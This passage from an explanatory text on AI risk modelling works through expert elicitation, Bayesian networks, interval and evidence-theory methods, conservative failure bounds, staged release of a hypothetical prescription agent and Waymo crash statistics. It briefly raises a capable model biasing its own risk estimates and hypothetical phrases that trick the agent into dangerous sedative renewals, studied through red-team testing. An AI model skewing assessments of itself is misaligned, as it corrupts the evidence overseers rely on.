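Having a human review the answers helps, but there is little evidence of how much. In a separate check on a human reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but with only three errors tested, the exact binomial bound still allows that the reviewer could miss up to 63% of such errors.

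Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It concludes that language models can give coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risks, but that nobody has yet shown these to be accurate. It also points out that the method is circular, because the model making the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and that a capable model that understood the purpose of the exercise might bias its answers.

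Cooke's method could in principle score a language model the way it scores human experts, but the model may have memorised the answers to the test questions during training. The clinics could avoid this by drawing the questions from their own unpublished records. Until someone runs such tests for AI risks, a language model seems more useful for suggesting reasons and checking for gaps than as the only source of an estimate.

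### Likelihood bands and Bayesian networks

Experts who can't agree on a probability can sometimes agree on its order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose aspect-based search can suggest missing failure modes, therefore ask assessors to place likelihoods in broad bands. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the suggested calculation is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) · P(misuse, if it exists) · P(harm, if misused)

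This method needs much less input than the six-step method, and a band doesn't suggest more precision than the assessor has. But the uncertainty grows with each multiplication. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, and the three answers are 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%. The product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, a thousandfold range. An assessor who reports only the middle band leaves out most of that uncertainty. The bands are also too coarse to show many improvements, as are those of a risk matrix.

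A Bayesian network needs far more input. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another, with a table of probabilities for every node. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given month that a phrase for tricking the prescription agent is circulating online. If it is, there is a 50% chance of at least one dangerous sedative renewal that month, and otherwise the chance is 1%. The overall chance is then

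0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%

We can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If such a renewal occurs, the chance that the phrase is circulating rises from 10% to 0.05/0.059, or 85%, and the clinics should expect more cases.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to estimate whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. Murray's group uses a simple Bayesian network in which each step of an attack depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score. Jackson's group wants to include more of the conditions around an attack, such as email filters and other defences. Its example, a small network for phishing emails, is meant to illustrate the structure, not to estimate the risk.

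The main difficulty with a Bayesian network is filling in its probability tables. A yes-or-no node that depends on three other yes-or-no nodes needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. When there are no data, experts have to guess most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a cycle in which clinics block a phrase, people find a new one, and the clinics block that too.

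A network can also give too much weight to confident experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks the interaction checker misses 10% of dangerous sedative renewals, and targeted tests then find 30 misses in 100. If the expert's opinion counts as 20 cases, the combined estimate is (2 + 30)/120, or 27%. If a more confident expert gives the same estimate and it counts as 1,000 cases, the tests raise it only to 12%. Confidence was only loosely related to agreement in the ransomware study, so weights based on past accuracy, as in Cooke's method, would be easier to defend.

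### When more detail makes an estimate worse

Splitting a scenario into small steps makes each question easier to answer. A benchmark is also more likely to match a single step than a whole attack, and analysts can use the model to see where a safeguard would help most. Murray and colleagues also describe drawbacks. An expert who estimates a whole stage of an attack can allow for routes that nobody has written down, whereas a detailed model includes only the routes it lists. If experts imagine different routes when they estimate the small steps, their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

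Detail can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose experts split one probability into four steps and think they know each to within a factor of 1.5. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.25 in either direction. But if they underestimate every step by a factor of 1.5, the true probability is about five times their estimate, far outside the reported range. Participants in the 2026 workshop were sceptical that the available data justify very detailed models. Jackson and colleagues warn that such models can be extremely sensitive to assumptions with little evidence behind them. This criticism carries some weight because people who developed the six-step method, the likelihood bands and the threshold networks helped write the workshop report.

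The workshop report suggests that many current totals are in effect lower bounds, because they leave out unlisted scenarios. This may not hold if the estimates for the listed scenarios are too high. The cyber study, for example, left out any improvement in defences, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt AI faster. If defenders caught up, the true risk in its nine scenarios could be lower than the model's total. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat such a total as a guaranteed minimum, and certainly not as a maximum.

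Researchers normally settle such questions by comparing predictions with outcomes, as insurers compare flood models with flood records. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Researchers can still check parts of a model. In an uplift study, for instance, some people attempt a task with an AI system and others without one, and researchers compare the difference with what the experts predicted. The clinics could ask testers to make 200 attempts to trick the agent into renewing a sedative. At the estimated success rate of 5%, about ten would work. If 60 worked, the estimate for that step would be far too low, at least for people as skilled as the testers. The test would not measure how many members of the public will try.

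### Correct rankings from wrong numbers

The best defence of these models is that they can rank safeguards correctly even when their totals are wrong. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two models whose estimates of annual damage differ widely but which rank three safeguards in the same order. They argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

A risk model with inaccurate estimates can still rank options correctly if the error affects every option equally. Suppose that sending all sedative renewals to a doctor would prevent 90% of the successful attempts to trick the system, and a better checker would prevent 50%. Sending renewals to a doctor prevents more whether there would otherwise be one successful attempt a year or a hundred, so the clinics can compare the two options without knowing how many people will try.

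The ranking is less reliable when the options address different problems. At 100,000 points of harm for each dangerous renewal, the simulated range of 0.11 to 9 a year corresponds to 11,000 to 900,000 points a year, while delayed renewals cause 20,000. The model therefore can't establish whether the clinics would prevent more harm by stopping the tricks or the delays. Even for a single problem, the order can be wrong if the model misrepresents how people get through. If it attributes 80% of successful tricks to cleverly worded messages and 20% to forged documents, it will rank filtering messages above checking documents, but checking documents would be the better choice if the true shares were reversed.

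Comparing several models can expose such mistakes. The workshop report recommends it, citing weather forecasters, who average many models and give more weight to those with better records. AI risk models have no such records yet, so an assessor has to choose the weights by judgement. As with redundant components, models that rely on the same experts and benchmarks can make the same errors, so the clinics would learn more from a second model that different people built from different data, such as pharmacists' records of forged prescriptions.

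## Bounding ignorance and errors in the analysis itself

Tests, fault trees and expert judgement can produce estimates of the same failure rate that differ a thousandfold. The assessor then has to decide how to express that uncertainty and how much to allow for a mistake in the analysis itself.

### Six levels of treatment

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguished six levels of treating uncertainty, from naming a hazard to drawing a family of risk curves. An assessor can usually stop at the lowest level that settles the decision.

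| Level | What the assessor provides | Example for the prescription agent | Enough when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The name of the hazard | The agent could approve a dangerous renewal | The remedy is so cheap that the clinics would adopt it anyway |
| 1 | The worst case | All 20 faxed renewals a year go wrong | The clinics can tolerate the worst case or easily avoid it |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 300 dangerous renewals a year | The bound is below the target |
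| 3 | A best estimate | 1,000 delayed renewals a year | Failures are common and only the average matters |
| 4 | One risk curve | The chance of at least one dangerous renewal in a year, of at least two, and so on | Extreme years matter, but more evidence is not an option |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | A separate curve for each plausible failure rate | The clinics could still pay for more evidence |

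Levels 4 and 5 differ in whether the assessor mixes luck with ignorance. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% probability to a failure rate of 10^−8, 30% to 10^−7 and 20% to 10^−6. With a million requests a year, the chances are as follows.

| Failure rate | Probability of this rate | At least one dangerous renewal in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 50% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 10^−7 | 30% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
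| 10^−6 | 20% | 63% | 26% |
| Weighted average | | 16% | 5.4% |

A level-4 report would contain only the bottom row. Clinics that read it couldn't tell that almost four-fifths of the 16% comes from the possibility that the rate is 10^−6. With the separate rows, they might decide to pay for three million tests. An agent with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all.

### Intervals and probability boxes

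The weights of 50%, 30% and 20% are the hardest part of that table to justify. An assessor who can defend the range of rates but not the weights can omit the weights and report only the extremes. The chance of at least one dangerous renewal in a year is then between 1% and 63%, and the chance of at least two is between 0.005% and 26%. Plotted against the number of renewals, these lower and upper bounds form two curves, which analysts call a probability box, or p-box. The true curve lies inside the box, but the assessor makes no claim about where. As with likelihood bands, multiplying uncertain quantities makes the box wider.

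*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains intervals by comparing them with coin tosses. A probability between 25% and 50% means that the event is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss. In the paper's real example, a language model ranked equally qualified white and Black men for jobs. By a common American rule of thumb, a selection is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. The model's rankings were unfair by that rule about 55% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 54.1% to 56.7%. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 67%, which they derived from a test of statistical significance, the figure fell to about 21%. They therefore suggested an interval from 19.7% to 56.7%. Because the sample was so large, chance added only about one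 percentage point in each direction, and nearly all of the interval's width came from not knowing which definition of unfairness to use.

Many published results omit even the uncertainty due to chance. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 28 sets of results on fairness in AI hiring, and 21 gave single figures without any measure of variability.

They also recommend rating the knowledge behind each probability as strong, moderate or weak. For the prescription agent, a bound from 10,000 independent and well-graded tests might rate as strong, while the experts' range of 0.11 to 9 sedative renewals a year would rate as weak. The rating describes the evidence, so a careful assessor with poor data should still report weak knowledge. The clinics can't use it to calculate how much wider the range ought to be, but they can use it to see that the two figures aren't equally reliable.

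### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. Belief is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

Plausibility of a claim = 1 − Belief in its opposite

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so our Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two sides do not, so the Plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is our ignorance about the three unseen sides.

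The probability of a star depends on what we assume about the hidden sides. If they resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. If each hidden side has an even chance of having a star, the probability is 5/12, or about 42%. We can't tell from the visible sides which assumption is better.

The prescription agent could present the same problem. Suppose the clinics keep patients' records in six equally common formats. An assessor finds that the agent misreads one format and reads two correctly, but hasn't tested the other three. The share of requests with a misread record is then between 1/6 and 4/6.

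Lohn argues that AI catastrophes are mostly a matter of ignorance, like the hidden sides, and that a single probability can conceal what experts disagree about. In the forecasting project where one group's probability of catastrophe was 250 times the other's, both groups could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would have had strong evidence against it (0.4995) and the concerned group almost none (0.0015). Nobody asked the forecasters for these figures, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest their Beliefs did differ. The example shows only that we can't tell from the two probabilities alone whether the Beliefs differed.

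Combining several experts' answers is less straightforward. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

and the Plausibility is 1, because neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. If instead the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts this as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both become 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. All of these rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which they don't if they have read the same articles.

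The same two statements can give a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and warns that, after such combinations, Belief and Plausibility may no longer be lower and upper bounds on a probability. Belief and Plausibility seem most useful for describing one body of evidence, as with the die or the record formats, and least useful for combining the views of experts who disagree.

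### Does a decision need a single probability?

Suppose a doctor could check every request for a misread record. Each check causes delays that do 1 point of harm, and each misread record does 2.5 points of harm on average, so checking is worthwhile if the agent misreads more than 40% of records. The evidence is consistent with any rate from 17% to 67%, but the clinics still have to decide whether to check.

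Bayesians argue that whichever option the clinics choose, they are acting as if the probability were above or below 40%, so they should state a probability and use it consistently in their choices. Paté-Cornell takes this approach in her 2025 introduction to risk analysis. Bayesian probability measures both chance and ignorance with a single number, and a rational decision maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes to that person.

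A defender of intervals can reply that the range shows whether the choice of a single number matters. If a misread record did 10 points of harm, checking would be worthwhile at any misread rate above 10%, which covers the whole range. If it did 1.2 points, the rate would have to exceed 83%, which is higher than any value in the range. At 2.5 points, the decision depends on the hidden formats. The clinics would not check if they estimated the rate at 1/3 but would if they estimated it at 5/12, and both estimates fit the evidence, so they should test the other three formats.

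A Bayesian can get the same advice from a full probability distribution over the misread rate, because it also shows the value of gathering more evidence. But that distribution needs a prior, and after the same clean tests, two assessors who both claimed to start from ignorance put the agent's chance of meeting its target at 0.1% and 27%. When no more evidence is available and the interval includes the break-even point, the Bayesians are right that the clinics must choose a number, or a rule such as preparing for the worst plausible value. Lohn's advice is compatible with this, since he would have policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, still calls Belief and Plausibility a rich language for describing evidence.

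### What partial confidence guarantees

Experts can seldom describe a full distribution, but one might be willing to say "I am 99% sure that the failure rate is below 10^−4". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates what such a statement guarantees.

Let y be the claimed limit and x the expert's doubt. With probability 1 − x the rate is no higher than y, and the worst value it can have is y itself. With probability x the rate is above y, and the worst possible value is 1, which means that the system fails every time. The chance that the next request fails is therefore at most

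(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

For y = 10^−4 and x = 0.01, this is 0.0101. Being 99% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore guarantees only a rate of about one in 100, or 10,000 dangerous renewals a year. Almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming a lower rate with the same confidence would hardly help. Guaranteeing the clinics' target of 10^−7 would require the expert's doubt to be less than one in ten million.

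Bishop and colleagues had seen less strict reasoning when British assessors considered the shutdown software of the Sizewell B reactor. Some of the reasoning seemed to be that the assessors were fairly confident of a failure probability below 10^−4, so they could safely treat 10^−3 as certain. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the lower figure, but there was no clear record of how confident the assessors were.

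### Adding failure-free operation

A system that fails every time can't pass even one test, so a few clean tests rule out the most extreme possibility. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such tests with a partial belief. It considers every prior that fits what the expert said and uses the one that gives the worst result. For the statement above, Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on the rate y and probability x on a single higher rate z. After n clean tests, the chance that the next request fails is at most

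[(1 − x)(1 − y)^n · y + x(1 − z)^n · z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n]

for whichever z makes this largest. If z were very high, the agent would almost certainly have failed a test, and if z were close to y, it would add little. The worst value is about 1/n above y, and when x is small the result is roughly

y + x/(e · n), where e ≈ 2.718

An expert who is 99% sure of a rate below 10^−4 would get these figures for the prescription agent.

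| Clean tests | Worst-case chance that the next request fails | Dangerous renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% | 10,100 |
| 100 | 0.0137% | 137 |
| 10,000 | 0.01004% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.01% | 100 |

The first hundred tests cut the figure more than seventyfold, but no number of tests can bring it below y. This makes the method far too pessimistic for the clinics' target. By the rule of three, 30 million tests without a failure would alone support a bound of 10^−7 at 95% confidence, a thousand times lower than y. The method can't go below y because the worst-case prior puts all of the expert's belief in low rates at exactly 10^−4, although the expert presumably thinks lower rates are possible too.

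The result also applies only to the next request. Before any tests, a 99% probability that the failure rate is at most 10^−4 implies at least a 98% chance of handling 100 requests without a failure, whereas raising 1 − 0.0101 to the 100th power gives only 36%. The assessor therefore has to find the worst prior separately for each question.

One remedy is for the expert to state a probability that the system has no faults at all. Clean tests then raise that probability towards 1, however small it was at the start. Bishop and colleagues' formula assigns the rest of the expert's belief in low failure rates to the rate y. This is no longer the worst case once the number of clean tests, n, is much larger than 1/y, because a system with a failure rate near 1/n could easily pass every test and still fail later. When such rates are included, an expert who starts with a 50% probability that the system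 is fault-free needs about 2.7 million clean tests to bring the worst-case chance of failure down to 10^−7. An expert who starts with 10% needs about 11 million.

In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, Zhao (2016) considers such perfection possible for sufficiently simple software. A checker that looks up drug interactions in a fixed table might qualify if engineers had formally verified its program. A language model that accepts requests in any wording is a much less plausible candidate, so this remedy would help the clinics more with the checker than with the agent. Zhao admits that some of the method's results are very conservative, but thinks they can still warn regulators about claims based on less rigorous reasoning.

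### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An expert's doubt may concern the argument as well as the system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the analysis is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

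Suppose a fault tree puts the rate of dangerous renewals at 10^−9 per request. There is a 0.1% chance that the tree has a serious flaw, and the rate would then be 1%. The overall probability for the next request is

10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−5

which is 10,000 times the figure from the tree. (Bishop's bound is the same formula with the assumption that a flaw makes failure certain.) As with the suspected hidden flaw, the average combines a near-certainty of no dangerous renewals with a small chance, here one in a thousand, of about 10,000 a year.

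A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures measures errors in risk analyses, and many of the errors were presumably too small to change a conclusion.

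To make the chance of a flaw easier to judge, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate, given the theory) · P(calculations correct)

The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An assessor of the prescription agent might be 99% confident in the theory that past requests resemble future ones, 95% confident in a fault tree that could have missed two patients with the same name, and 99% confident in the spreadsheet. The chance of at least one serious flaw is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 7%.

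A longer argument has more places for an error. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider, physicists estimated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10^−9 per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated. Five years after the collider started running, two other researchers found a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but even if such disasters were common, only people on surviving planets could make that observation. After correcting for this, the two researchers calculated an even lower risk, below 10^−12 per year. An analysis can therefore contain a flaw even when the risk is below the estimated limit.

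### If the extra numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows how likely a flaw is or how high the risk would be if there were one. If each of those numbers in the fault-tree example could be ten times higher or lower, the overall probability could be anywhere from 10^−7 to 10^−3, which is too wide a range to serve as an estimate.

But reporting 10^−9 as the overall probability also involves guessing that flaws add almost nothing. With a 0.1% chance of a flaw, that is true only if the failure rate under a flawed analysis is well below one in a million. An assessor who believes this should give a reason. The formula is most useful for testing claims that a probability is very small, and matters little when the probability is large. If an analysis estimates that 5% of renewals will arrive late, a 0.1% chance of a flaw hardly changes the figure.

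Test results can also replace part of the guess. If the agent failed on 1% of requests, it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three puts the rate below 3 × 10^−4 even if the fault tree is worthless, so the flaw contributes about 3 × 10^−7 to the estimated failure probability instead of 10^−5. This bound doesn't hold if the tests share the flaw, for example if the tree and the tests both leave out patients with the same name.

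A second argument helps for the same reason. If two arguments are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the failure rate is 1% when both are flawed, this case contributes 10^−8 to the overall probability of failure. But arguments, like components, can have common-cause failures. If 10% of the flaws in one argument also affect the other, the contribution rises to about 10^−6.

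Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. An unknown error could make the true risk lower or higher than the estimate, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Small probabilities can be known, since lottery operators calculate them correctly. The argument also applies to itself, because a corrected figure could be wrong too. But even if there is a 90% chance that a report's figure of 10^−9 is right and a 10% chance that a corrected figure of 10^−6 is right, the average is about 10^−7, a hundred times the report's estimate.

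### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The Reactor Safety Study, which in 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation, also gave ranges for its estimates. In 1978, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US nuclear regulator and concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities of severe accidents. In January 1979, the regulator accepted many of the criticisms and withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

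The accident at Three Mile Island two months later supported parts of the study, which had rated small coolant leaks as more likely than large ones and had allowed for operator mistakes. A small leak and operator mistakes both contributed to the accident. The rate later recorded worldwide was about four times the predicted rate, which is also fairly close for a novel estimate of a rare event. This is consistent with the reviewers' complaint, which was mainly about the confidence placed in the figures.

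The study's treatment of tsunamis is a better example of a hidden condition. The study noted that waves could reach coastal plants, but counted the risk as negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves. That conclusion is correct if the designers know how large the waves can be. The wave that hit the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011 was far higher than the plant's designers had assumed.

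NASA's figures for the Space Shuttle were much further apart. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from managers' figure of about 1 in 100,000 per flight to working engineers' figure of about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one. It lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights is about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers'.

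These cases are famous because accidents followed, and people are less likely to remember estimates that were too high. The managers' figure also didn't come from a detailed risk analysis, so it is better evidence about unsupported numbers than about fault trees. Still, it allows a rough test of Ord's correction. A manager who gave the engineers a 1% chance of being right would have raised the estimate elevenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. The new estimate would still have been more than a hundred times lower than the rate at which NASA lost Shuttles. To get closer, the manager would have had to ask the engineers why they thought the risk was so high.

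## Updating the estimate after deployment

The Shuttle's record showed whose estimate was closer only after two crews had died. To learn the prescription agent's failure rate from real use without harming patients, the clinics could release it in stages.

### Staged release

At first, a pharmacist reviews each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. The clinics give the agent more requests as long as the pharmacists find no dangerous renewals. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the probability of a dangerous renewal falls as the pharmacists review more decisions without finding one.

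| Reviewed requests so far | Time at full volume | Pharmacists' time | 95% upper bound | Possible dangerous renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 day | 100 hours | 10^−3 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 11 days | 1,000 hours | 10^−4 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 110 days | 10,000 hours | 10^−5 | 10 |

The stages limit harm because the clinics stop at the first dangerous renewal that a reviewer catches. If reviewers catch a share d of dangerous renewals, they miss at most (1 − d)/d on average before the first catch. With d = 0.8, that is at most 0.25, however unreliable the agent is. If the clinics instead released the agent to everyone without review and its failure rate was 10^−3, it would approve about 1,000 dangerous renewals in the first year.

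Even the last stage supports only a bound of 10^−5, which is 100 times the clinics' target of 10^−7. With the checker that uses dispensing records, the agent's own failure rate had to be below 5 × 10^−6. Showing this would take 600,000 requests without a failure, or about seven months of full review. The clinics could then review a random 5% of requests, or 50,000 a year. If the failure rate rose to 6 × 10^−5, they would have a 95% chance of noticing within a year, but by then the agent could have approved 60 dangerous renewals.

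### "Proven in use"

Engineers call a claim that rests on a system's operating history "proven in use". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures of 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free demands for the first two bounds. It adds that no failure can have gone unnoticed, future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and the failure rate must stay constant. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply "put in the numbers".

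In one of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a client has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, apparently enough to support a failure rate of one in ten million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood object that everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown counts as a single input, and that the same sequence will probably never occur again. This seems too strict, since we can learn about future runs from a random sample of past runs even if none of them recurs. Their other examples are more convincing. In one, a certain combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its clean history. In another, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals,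 but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, rules out evidence from earlier versions and rejects slightly relaxing the conditions in exchange for slightly lower confidence. A tiny change to software or its inputs can greatly change its behavior. For an agent that handles separate requests, however, a change that affects one request in 10,000 can raise the failure rate by at most 10^−4. That increase is tolerable if the claimed rate is 10^−3, but a claim of 10^−5 would no longer be supported.

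### What survives an update

Littlewood's rule of treating a program as new after every fix is safe but wasteful, because most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor use some of the old evidence. Suppose the clinics have reached a bound of 10^−5 when the vendor updates the agent, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version's failure rate is still below 10^−5. The worst-case chance that the next request fails is then about 1%, but it falls to 1.1 × 10^−5 after the new version handles 3,000 requests without a failure. If the assessor is only 90% sure, it falls to 2.3 × 10^−5 after the same 3,000 requests. These figures are averages over the assessor's beliefs rather than 95% bounds, but they are far below the 10^−3 bound that 3,000 requests support on their own.

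The assessor has to justify being 99% sure. One way is to give the new version the 300,000 requests that pharmacists have already reviewed, along with the patients' records as they were at the time. If it makes the same decision on 99.5% of them, pharmacists need to check only the other 1,500, which takes 50 hours instead of 10,000. Replaying the requests is much less informative if the vendor used them to train the new version. The replay also repeats any mistake the first reviewers missed, and it can't cover new drugs or kinds of patient that have appeared since then.

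The design of the system can also preserve evidence. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems in which a complex channel does the work and a very simple one brings the system to a safe state if the complex one fails dangerously. As the textbook chapter explains, the chance that the system fails on a demand is at most

C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

where C is the probability of a common-cause failure, P_A is the assessor's estimate of the complex channel's failure probability and P_B is the probability that the simple channel has any fault at all. If C is 10^−5 and the other two are 10^−3, the result is 1.1 × 10^−5. An update to the complex channel leaves the evidence about the simple one intact, so the assessor has to re-establish only the modest figure of 10^−3. But nearly all of the remaining risk comes from C, and an update could raise that too, for example if the new version starts relying on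 the same database as the simple channel.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the best public safety record of any AI system that acts without constant supervision. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars would have to drive

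3/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. However, the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If that were the only death, the calculation would require about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatalities.

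Waymo does have enough data for less severe crashes. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using police records and estimates of how far people drive. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The counts in this table are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method it uses.

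| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |

The upper end of the interval is 1.3 times the lower end for injuries, 1.6 times for airbag deployments and 14 times for serious injuries. The intervals widen because the mileage is the same in every row, but more severe crashes are rarer. Even so, the whole interval for serious injuries is far below the human rate, 85% to 99% lower if we treat that rate as exact. Showing that a rate is well below a benchmark takes much less data than measuring the rate precisely.

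These figures combine every software version Waymo has used, so they describe the average effect of its cars so far rather than the safety of the current release, which Waymo assesses separately. Comparing the June figures with the March edition suggests that Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, compared with about eight expected at the human rate. That is encouraging for recent versions, but some recent serious crashes may be missing because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report.

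Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed versions of the comparison. The largest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The 68% figure covers only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. The researchers had to judge this from the companies' descriptions, and they classed about 22% of crashes as reportable. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar standard, and it classed about 27% as reportable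 or possibly reportable.

### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Critics argue that the human benchmark is too easy to beat. It includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which newer human-driven cars also have.

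Insurance data suggest that newer cars explain only a little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Because Waymo took part, the study isn't fully independent.

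Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. But suppose impaired and distracted drivers caused half of human drivers' injury crashes while driving hardly any miles. Removing them would halve the human rate to about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. The difference would disappear only if those drivers caused 82% of the injury crashes. The comparison with the average driver is also useful for predicting how road safety would change if Waymo's cars replaced typical driving.

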